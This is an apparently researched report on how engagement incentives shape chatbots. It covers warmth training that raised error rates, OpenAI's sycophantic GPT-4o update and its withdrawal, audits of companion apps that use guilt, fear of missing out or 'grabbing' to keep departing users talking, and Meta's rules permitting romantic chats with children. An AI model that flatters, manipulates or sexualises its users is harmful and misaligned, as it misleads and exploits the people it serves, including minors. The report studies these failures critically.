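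The rate of wrong answers rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points across questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, with increases ranging from 4.9 on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. The increase was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 12.1 when the user expressed both an emotion and a false belief. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.

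The researchers checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test, so they had not simply become less capable. They refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their replies were shorter, but this accounted for little of the difference in error rates. In the most informative check, the researchers trained models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, did this with two models, and the published version added GPT-4o. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining in itself was not the cause.

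Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that, in the human writing from which models learn, warmth often goes together with softening the truth. Training a model to sound like a sympathetic friend could therefore also make it reluctant to contradict users. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it to be, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. Rewarding accuracy along with warmth might prevent the loss of accuracy, but the experiment did not test this.

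Han and colleagues found that rewarding hearts made the assistant more cheerful, and that their heart score was nearly the same for true and false replies. If cheerfulness learned this way has the same side effect as warmth learned by imitation, rewarding approval would lower accuracy even if users never rewarded a false statement. Nobody has tested that link directly. A direct test would require little more than giving Meta's three versions the questions that Ibrahim and colleagues used.

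### From experiments to commercial products

Most of the experiments that produced clear harm used models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, several of which are now years old. How this biases the results is unclear. A more capable model could be better at recognising a vulnerable user, but its safety training might also hold up better. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Among the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, the rate of inappropriate agreement without a profile ranged from 0.2% to 48%, so developers can evidently keep sycophancy low, at least on a test of single questions.

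Most evidence about commercial training with real users comes from Chai and Meta, which chose what to publish. Han and colleagues removed the numbers from a chart of how often users gave hearts, and Nie and colleagues describe the development of conversational models as "largely opaque". Companies that found serious harm in their own tests would have little reason to publish it, so published results probably overrepresent methods that worked. OpenAI is an exception because it had to explain publicly what went wrong after it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to GPT-4o's training reward in April 2025.

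## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people. OpenAI published a long explanation on May 2. That November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries published a New York Times investigation based on interviews with current and former OpenAI employees. The investigation has less detail than OpenAI's explanation on how the company trained the model, but more on how managers chose it.

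### From test version to rollback

OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes to improve science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in an A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

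HH also had to go through a hands-on check by staff, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the check. A member of the team said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI gives a milder account of this stage. It says that some expert testers found the model slightly off but worried more about its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The two accounts could both be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal review. OpenAI needed a better test if the testers felt only a vague unease, whereas managers needed to listen to them if they had named the problem.

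Managers had good test results, but a few experts had doubts about the model. OpenAI says it launched the model "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and calls the launch the wrong decision.

The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design, called it "super engaging" in a post quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described the new version as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes".

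Users complained right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another told ChatGPT he was going to stop taking his medication, and the reply began "I am so proud of you", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025).

A reporter's experience suggests why people in the A/B test might have liked the same behaviour. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) describes asking ChatGPT for feedback on an outline, which it called "amazing" and "a game-changer". She enjoyed the praise until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. People who rate a single reply may enjoy praise that they would distrust if they kept receiving it.

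On April 27, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", as quoted in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) sets out the two versions, which a hacker had extracted. The old prompt included an instruction to try to match the user's "vibe", while the new one included instructions to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was a temporary fix.

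OpenAI began the full rollback on Monday, April 28, and it took about 24 hours. It restored GG, a version from late March that OpenAI publicly described as more balanced. GG may have been more balanced than HH, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was one of the "sycophant-y" versions Altman had been referring to. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

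### What OpenAI blamed

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. In a more specific post on May 2, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory and fresher data. The feedback change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", but does not say what that signal measured.

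Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. Suppose the original training scores an honest reply 6 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 2.5 points. The honest reply still leads by 3.5 points with any one change and by 1 point with any two. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 1.5 points and training begins to favour it, which testing the changes one at a time would not have revealed.

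In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are blunter, reporting that the teams that examined HH found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither account describes the most direct test, which is to retrain HH without the thumbs signal and compare the results.

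If OpenAI first rewarded thumbs-up clicks in the April update, those clicks cannot explain why GG, the March version, was also sycophantic. A December 2025 Wall Street Journal report, reprinted in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, suggests an older cause. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred. People involved in training said that GPT-4o had learned largely from these choices, through a method called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

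Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers. Engineers therefore kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. If this account is right, the April update strengthened an existing pressure towards flattery. The account is also consistent with LM Arena voters' preference for undeserved validation.

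None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although the company's Model Spec, its written rules for model behavior, already discouraged it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a crime, so a model that flatters ordinary users can easily pass them. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

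### What the incident shows about metrics

The incident provides its strongest evidence about launch decisions. OpenAI says favourable A/B results led it to launch HH, and according to the employees, one of HH's two advantages was that users were more likely to return daily. Usage data therefore helped a more sycophantic version reach the public, despite objections from the people whose job was to judge its manner.

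OpenAI has not published the A/B results, so it is unknown how much the usage data mattered. Users also preferred HH, so managers might have chosen it even if return rates had been equal. The size of the difference also matters. With half a million people on each version, a rise in daily return from 40% to 40.4% would be too large to put down to chance but weak grounds for overruling the testers, while a rise to 45% would have been much more tempting.

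OpenAI withdrew HH within days, even though it had performed better on the company's own measures. This counts against the idea that usage always takes priority. But the withdrawal followed public ridicule, which a more subtly flattering model might not have drawn.

The evidence about the training reward concerns whether users liked a reply, which is different from whether they came back. OpenAI confirms that it rewarded thumbs-up clicks, and the Journal's sources describe rewards based on side-by-side choices. Neither they nor the employees interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that OpenAI used retention or time spent as a reward.

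Approval and usage can still rise together. The report reprinted by Low links GPT-4o's training on user signals to a large increase in daily active users, which staff could follow on internal dashboards. One person who worked on the model called it a "wow" bump. This is a single description without a figure, but it suggests how a company could increase usage through training without rewarding usage directly. The effect on conversations is harder to predict. Meta's assistant began saying goodbye too soon when it was rewarded for earning hearts, whereas HH was too eager to keep talking.

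Memory may have made GPT-4o's flattery worse for some people, and a new system prompt reduced it overnight, but there is no evidence that OpenAI designed either to raise engagement.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has documented

OpenAI promised to change how it tests, approves and announces updates. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) found that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Its questions included who had authorised the release and what results a model needed to launch. OpenAI has since documented more, mainly in the system cards it publishes with new models.

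The clearest progress is on testing for sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model on a fixed set of messages, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users of GPT-5 and 75% less common for paying users. These figures support the employees who said the rollback had left a sycophantic model in place, though OpenAI does not report how often either model flattered people.

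OpenAI also made a sycophancy score part of GPT-5's training reward. This penalises flattery directly, but a model can learn to avoid only the flattery that the grader detects. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had warned Goldman that training might teach a model not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". The system card does not make clear whether OpenAI used the same grader for training and testing. If it did, the improved test score is weaker evidence that sycophancy fell.

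Later system cards concentrate on related risks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance in October 2025. OpenAI simulated long conversations about emotional reliance and mental health for its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). It also checked real conversations during online experiments and found no increase in undesirable replies. But the card's safety sections give no separate score for sycophancy. A good result on emotional reliance does not rule out sycophancy, because a chatbot can praise every business plan without encouraging anyone to depend on it.

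OpenAI also promised to treat a model's personality as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block a model before staff use it internally. OpenAI introduced these tests as part of its response to Astra's hacking abilities, so they don't show that flattery alone would stop a release. In June 2025, OpenAI also rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags.

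The record on its other promises is mixed.

| Promise | What OpenAI has documented |
|---|---|
| Give hands-on testing more weight | Outsiders cannot check how managers weigh it |
| Offer opt-in "alpha" tests for some updates | The release notes to August 2026 mention none |
| Announce even subtle updates | The notes cover many, including a system-prompt change in January 2026 |
| List known limitations | The notes list them for a voice update in June 2025, but not for chat-style updates in February, March and May 2026 |
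| Let users choose a personality | Users can choose a style and adjust warmth and emoji use |
| Seek public input on default behaviour | OpenAI used such input in its September 2025 revision of the Model Spec |
| Give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction | The release notes describe no measure of it |

OpenAI's release notes have become more informative about style. In August 2024 the company wrote that users tended to prefer a new version of GPT-4o but that it could not say exactly how the replies differed. In March 2026 it announced that an update would reduce teaser-style phrases such as "You'll never believe…", confirming that ChatGPT had been using them.

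The promise about long-term satisfaction is the most relevant to OpenAI's first diagnosis, but it is also the vaguest. The company could measure satisfaction by asking people months later whether ChatGPT had helped them, or by counting how many still used it. The second method would have the same weaknesses as other retention measures.

OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to stop user feedback from becoming too powerful. But in a December 2025 memo, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said the company should, for example, be at the top of LM Arena. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing to make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable.

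## Audits of goodbyes, follow-up messages and notifications

Researchers have audited companion apps by saying goodbye to a chatbot and recording its reply, and by staying away for a day and seeing what arrives on the phone. Outsiders can do both without access to the kind of test results that OpenAI's managers had before they launched the GPT-4o update.

### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

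Many people close an app without saying goodbye, so De Freitas and colleagues first measured how often users do say it. They searched three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, including "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with the older chatbot Cleverbot, 11.5% of 20,810 with the wellness app Flourish, and 11.8% of 2,198 from an earlier experiment on loneliness. The share exceeded half in the longest conversations, partly because a longer conversation has more chances for one of these expressions to appear.

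For the audit, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot, then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies per app, using a new account or a fresh conversation each time so the app's memory would not affect the result. Two of them then read all 1,200 replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Most of the examples below appear in the Harvard Gazette's article about the study, *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

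| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Emotional pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | An offer to show the user a selfie | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% |
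| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on talking | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5%, Chai to 13.5% and Flourish to none. The study's headline figure of 37% (374 of 1,000 replies) excludes Flourish. Including it would lower the average to 31%. Both averages weight the apps equally, regardless of how many users each has.

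Flourish gave no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, which shows that a friendly chatbot can let users leave without manipulating them. If its true rate were 1.5%, the chance of this result would be only about 5%. De Freitas and colleagues had predicted it because Flourish aims to support wellness, not to keep users. But its business model may not be the reason, because Flourish also offers a single wellness companion, while most of the other apps offer a catalogue of role-play characters.

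Manipulative replies to goodbyes also occur in fewer than 37% of all conversations, because people don't always say goodbye. If people said goodbye to the five apps as often as they did in the three sets of conversations, about 4% to 9% of all conversations with the apps would include such a reply. This estimate is rough because none of the three sets came from those apps.

### What the replies do to people who are leaving

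De Freitas and colleagues then ran three experiments with 3,458 US adults, after exclusions. (The paper's summary gives 3,300 people and four experiments.) In the first, 1,161 people chatted for fifteen minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

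In another of the experiments, 1,137 people read a one-line goodbye to a fictional app, followed by either one of the same manipulative replies or a neutral one. They rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table combines the two sets of results.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time spent | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
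| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five tactics kept people talking. The widely quoted figure of "up to 14×" refers to messages sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply, in which Jessie said she wanted to say one more thing. The ratio is large because people who received a neutral farewell sent almost nothing. People who received the fear-of-missing-out reply sent about three and a half more messages and stayed 82 seconds longer. The other tactics increased messages four- to sevenfold. The fear-of-missing-out tactic was one of the less common ones in the audit, appearing in about 6% of replies from the five apps.

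Some of that effect comes from the wording, because a person has to reply to find out what the "one more thing" is. But the second and third messages were optional.

After the first experiment, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained the reply had made them feel. Curiosity statistically accounted for part of the fear-of-missing-out effect. Anger accounted for part of the increase in messages under every tactic, but not the increase in time, which suggests that people sent short, irritated answers. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects, so people did not seem to be staying for fun. This analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups because the researchers could randomly assign replies but not feelings.

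The remaining experiment, which gives firmer evidence about enjoyment, compared the fear-of-missing-out reply with a neutral farewell among 1,160 people who had chatted for either five or fifteen minutes. Average curiosity was about 68 out of 100 after the fear-of-missing-out reply and 51 after the neutral farewell, while expected enjoyment of further chat was about 57 in both groups. The reply worked equally well after the shorter conversation, so its effect does not depend on much of a relationship.

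The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. Three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One participant, whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm, offered to come back after eight that evening. Another told her, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

Intention to quit rose for only three of the five tactics, and not for fear of missing out, which had kept people longest. In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, a podcast episode, De Freitas draws the worrying conclusion that people are poor at detecting the tactic that works best. His data support the slightly weaker claim that participants rated the fear-of-missing-out reply as more manipulative than the neutral one but were no more inclined to quit. A company that tracked both usage and complaints could therefore still conclude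 that the tactic was harmless.

None of the experiments followed people over time. The participants were paid, had no attachment to Jessie and said goodbye to her once. Someone who hears a teasing farewell every night may learn to ignore it, as Facebook's users apparently learned to ignore trivial notifications. Or they may come to expect it and stay up for it.

### Evidence from 2026

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 test of five companion apps by researchers at Trinity College Dublin: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher followed a script on each app, and others annotated recordings of the sessions. When the tester announced that they would unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character began its reply with "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss the tester deeply. The Replika and Linky characters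 asked for a reason. HiWaifu's character tried mild guilt and then walked away, while Paradot's sent a picture of itself with a blank expression and no text.

These replies resemble those in the farewell audit, but Rauh and colleagues' study is not a replication of it. They sent one message per app, only Replika was in both studies, and deleting an app is a bigger step than ending a chat for the night. Many subscription businesses also ask departing customers why they are leaving.

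Interviews give a better idea of what such behaviour is like over months. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, and 13 also shared parts of their chat histories. Several described companions that kept ending their messages with a question. One user's ChatGPT companion would send him off to school and ask him to tell it that night how his day had gone. A woman who had decided to delete Replika after an exam found its farewell so emotional that she wondered whether to keep the app.

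Another participant's companion, on the app BIMOBIMO, would get angry and block her. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day, after which she had to pay, so the clinging behaviour earned the company money directly. Chen and Hiniker recruited some participants from among people who had posted publicly about their relationships, so we can tell from their sample that these things happen, but not how often.

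*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), by contrast, found a decline in follow-up questions when GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika responded to people in distress. GPT-4.1, for example, asked fewer over four weeks of use. The study treats this as a failing, because a question can help a distressed person think a problem through instead of dwelling on it. Chen and Hiniker treat constant follow-up questions as coaxing. Both views can be right, because a question about someone's grief serves a different purpose from one asked after they have said goodnight, and an audit that only counted questions would not distinguish the two.

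### Where a clinging goodbye comes from

An audit records what a chatbot does, but it may not show why. De Freitas and colleagues write that some apps "actively exploit" the moment when a user says goodbye, but they leave open whether the behaviour comes from training, developers' instructions or some side effect, and whether the designers know about it.

Fiction is one possible source of these replies. Language models learn from stories in which lovers beg each other to stay, and companion apps have them play such characters. In the worst reply that Chen and Hiniker report, a Character.AI companion threatened suicide when his user wanted to break up with him. Another user had created the character, basing him on a figure from a book who has a mental illness, so the threat may have fit the role. It is therefore poor evidence that anyone at the company wanted the threat made, but that does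 not excuse the company, which could have stopped any character from making it.

The audit's researchers chose at random among popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, so the high rates on PolyBuzz and Talkie may likewise partly reflect which characters their users write and like. Replika offers a single companion, so users' taste in characters is less likely to explain its 31% rate.

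Ordinary manners are another source of such replies. *Everything Counts* (2025), a close study of conversations between people and a talking robot, describes a man who says goodbye abruptly. The robot asks, "do you have to leave?", and the man apologises and says he has to go. According to the analysis, the question is appropriate because an abrupt goodbye normally calls for a reason. GPT-4o, which De Freitas and colleagues had told to keep asking engaging questions, also left abruptly, after four exchanges. Some of the replies they coded as "premature exit", the most common tactic, may therefore be a model's imitation of what a surprised person would say, but this does not explain replies that describe grabbing the user's arm.

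The differences between apps also don't closely match what is known about training. Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial companions, even though its 2023 experiments rewarded replies that kept users talking. Chai may have changed its methods since, but inferring its training reward from its chatbot's goodbyes would probably have led to the wrong conclusion.

Outsiders could narrow down the causes by giving the same character description to several underlying models and sending each the same goodbyes. Training would be the likelier cause if the clinging disappeared with a different model, and the character description would be if the clinging persisted across models. Showing intent would still require internal evidence, such as the hidden instructions or a record of what managers knew when they approved a version.

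Protecting consumers may not require waiting for that evidence. Rauh and colleagues use a definition of manipulative design that covers anything that steers users to the company's benefit and at the users' expense, whatever the designer intended. Since 2025, AI companion companies have had access to a published study of how often their products do this.

### Messages that arrive while the user is away

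Notifications are better evidence of intent than goodbyes, because someone has to build the feature and decide when it should run, whereas a language model can produce a needy goodbye that nobody planned.

Rauh and colleagues checked each app after 4 hours and again after 25 hours without use. Linky stood out for sending dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive. Users had to change at least four settings on two screens to turn them off. Linky also lets its users chat with one another, so it was unclear which messages came from AI characters and which came from people.

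Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for turning on notifications. Those two apps and Replika also rewarded the first visit each day, as mobile games do. Replika kept a "diary" of what its character had supposedly done and thought while the user was away. A model would not start offering such rewards by accident, so these features clearly show that the companies wanted people to return. The audit did not test whether the features worked.

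A company can also decide to send notifications but leave the wording to a model. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants visited her boyfriend, her Character.AI companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she was "with a person and not me right now". The app's developers presumably chose to let characters write first, but they may not have anticipated jealous messages.

In July 2025 Business Insider reported, based on leaked documents, that Meta was working with Alignerr, a data-labelling company, on chatbots that follow up on past conversations without a prompt. Users create these chatbots in a tool called AI Studio. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025), the project, known as Omni, aimed to bring users back and raise retention. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted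 messages* quotes another stated aim, to "provide value for users".

In Meta's test, a chatbot could send only one unprompted message, and only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within a 14-day period, The Decoder reported. Meta confirmed the test and stressed that chatbots follow up only after the user has started a conversation and only within 14 days, according to TechCentral.ie. In one sample message, quoted in BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged*, a character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" offers recommendations for the user's next movie night.

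Meta's design is far less intrusive than Linky's because it allows only one follow-up message. But users can reach the five-message threshold in one short chat, so it excludes few people besides those who opened a chatbot by accident. Users who start a conversation about films also haven't asked the chatbot to bring them up again the following week.

Assistants now also start conversations, often because users have asked them to. Since January 2025, ChatGPT has offered scheduled tasks, which let users request a reminder or a news summary at a set time. That September, OpenAI added Pulse, a daily set of updates that ChatGPT prepares from past chats and other information. OpenAI's dots go further by looking for things their owner might want done.

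| Message | What sets it off | What the user has asked for |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT scheduled task | A time that the user chose | That message |
| ChatGPT Pulse | A new day | A daily update, on topics that ChatGPT picks |
| Message from a dot | News that bears on a task, such as a price cut | Help with the task |
| Follow-up from a Meta AI Studio character | An earlier chat of at least five messages | Nothing |
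| Linky notification | Unclear, but dozens arrive each day | Nothing, beyond leaving notifications on |

The entries at the top and bottom of the table are easy to judge. Pulse is harder because users have agreed to it and may find every update useful, but it also gives them a reason to open ChatGPT each morning, much like a game's daily reward.

Auditors can distinguish useful reminders from messages meant to bring people back by checking whether they depend on the user's absence. A reminder to take medicine at eight o'clock should arrive even if the person was using the app five minutes earlier, whereas a message meant to bring people back has no purpose while they are using the app. An auditor could set up two identical accounts, use one every day, leave the other idle, and compare what each receives. If the idle account gets more messages, or more emotional ones, the company has built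 a feature that responds to users' absence.

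## Company documents and launches: AI characters, romance and sexual content

A leaked rulebook and a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico have made public some of what Meta's managers knew about its chatbots, mostly about how romantic or sexual its AI characters could be, and with whom. The information about OpenAI comes from former employees' recollections and from a plan for adult content that the company announced and then shelved.

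### Chatbots beside friends' messages

Snapchat, a messaging app popular with teenagers, gave all its users a chatbot called My AI in April 2023. It ran on OpenAI's technology and appeared above friends in the chat list. At first, only paying subscribers could remove it. In June, Snapchat's owner said that more than 150 million people had sent it over 10 billion messages, an average of about 67 each. The number of users is weak evidence of demand, because many may have tried My AI only because it was already in their chat list.

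Meta's first AI characters show that a persona alone does not attract people. In 2023 the company launched chatbots that looked like celebrities but played other characters. It shut them down the next year to focus on AI Studio, a tool that lets people make their own chatbots, according to Peters in *Meta moves on from its celebrity lookalike AI chatbots*. Meta also ran AI-generated Instagram and Facebook profiles of invented people. Users "almost universally ignored them", 404 Media reported, and the profiles had stopped posting by April 2024.

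AI Studio, which Meta launched in 2024, lets users create their own AI characters. They choose a character's name, personality, tone and picture, and can keep it private, share it with friends or let anyone chat with it on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp or the web (Meta, 2024). The company no longer has to guess which characters people want. Meta's character team had more success with this kind of product, as most of its updates raised engagement.

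Meta could offer a new chatbot to all of Instagram's existing users at once, without persuading anyone to install another app. In March 2024 Instagram had 1,030,640 adult monthly users in New Mexico and 195,453 aged 13 to 17, according to expert testimony cited in the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). About 16% of these users were under 18, so a flirtatious character would reach many minors unless Meta kept them out.

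Conversations also supply personal data. Someone's likes may suggest an interest in travel, but asking a chatbot to plan a week in Lisbon with two children reveals the destination, the length of the trip and who is going. According to *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025), Instagram's privacy policy has covered such conversations since December 16, 2025, and lets Meta use them to personalise content and advertisements across its products. A chat without advertisements can therefore earn Meta money if it helps the company choose a better advertisement for the person's feed. Any estimate of how much this adds to Meta's revenue would be an assumption, but it gives the company a reason to want long and candid conversations.

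### Meta's rules on romantic chats with children

In August 2025 Horwitz, who had co-written the 2021 investigation of Facebook's news feed, reported for Reuters on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It runs to more than 200 pages and tells staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when they build and train Meta's chatbots. One rule allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They could also describe a child as attractive, but not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

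The standards allowed chatbots to flirt with children but did not tell them to, and according to the document, acceptable replies are not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". A permissive rule matters more, though, when training encourages what it permits. Meta's character team rewarded replies that paid annotators found engaging. If annotators find flirtation engaging and the rules allow it, such training will tend to produce more of it without any further decision by managers.

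Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also admitted that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. According to the document, however, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. The passages could still have been an error, since people can approve a document of that length without reading every example.

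Messages released through the New Mexico case make an oversight a less likely explanation. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over its feeds and its failure to protect children from predators. In November 2025 he also won access to records about chatbots. Meta had objected that producing them so close to the trial was "entirely infeasible", according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025).

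Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the state's later filing. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to market under-18 romantic characters to adults. Global head of safety Antigone Davis agreed that staff should push to block them because "it sexualizes minors".

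The messages from the following two months contain only second-hand accounts of what Mark Zuckerberg wanted. One employee wrote that Zuckerberg thought companions should not have sexually explicit conversations with younger teenagers, at least, and that adults should not have romances with characters under 18. According to the summary of a February 20 meeting, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to present its approach in terms of "choice and non-censorship". In March, two employees discussed "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use. One wrote that staff had pushed hard for parental controls to turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision".

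Stone accused the state of cherry-picking, and said that even its selection showed Zuckerberg ordering that younger users should not have explicit chatbots. That is a fair reading of one message, and the filing cites nothing that Zuckerberg wrote himself. But a ban on explicit talk with younger teenagers still allows explicit talk with older ones and romance with all of them, so Meta's defence and the state's accusation are partly compatible.

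The messages are good evidence that safety staff had warned of the problem more than a year before the public learned of it, but weaker evidence of a commercial motive. Reuters quotes no messages about revenue, retention or user targets. The closest is an email from Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, who worried that sexual interactions could become the main way teenagers used the companions. He asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for". Clegg evidently expected demand for such interactions but argued against meeting it.

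Meta's chatbots also broke the company's existing rules. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who was an expert witness for the state, cited internal tests in which the chatbots violated content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. The 67% figure is the worst result rather than an average, and a test designed to provoke violations will find more of them than ordinary use would. Even so, the results mean that the written standards are a poor guide to what teenagers saw.

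### What changed for teenagers

Meta has tightened teenagers' access to its chatbots several times.

| Date | What Meta did | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Blocked minors from AI Studio | The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play |
| August 2025 | Removed the rules that allowed romantic role-play with children | Reuters asked about them |
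| January 2026 | Suspended teenagers' access to all AI characters | The New Mexico trial was days away |
| October 2026 | Let parents see the topics, but not the text, of a child's chats in the Meta AI app | Meta had lost in New Mexico and settled with 47 states |

In March 2025 Ella Irwin, Meta's head of generative AI safety, said that the industry's guardrails were an "overcorrection". In April Meta complained about people who "spend hours manipulating our products into extreme use cases", in a statement quoted by 404 Media. *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that Meta told Engadget it had announced new parental tools in October 2025 and was pausing access to its AI characters until the tools were ready. The replacement characters would stick to subjects such as sport and education, according to Fortune (2026), but Meta gave no release date.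 *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the October 2026 change. The timing suggests that publicity and litigation led Meta to act when internal warnings had not, although some of the changes may have been in preparation for months.

The judge in New Mexico, Bryan Biedscheid, devoted three paragraphs of his August judgment to chatbots. He observed that Meta had spent much of the case describing how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that they did not use its chatbots as intended. He ordered Meta to prevent under-18s in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor.

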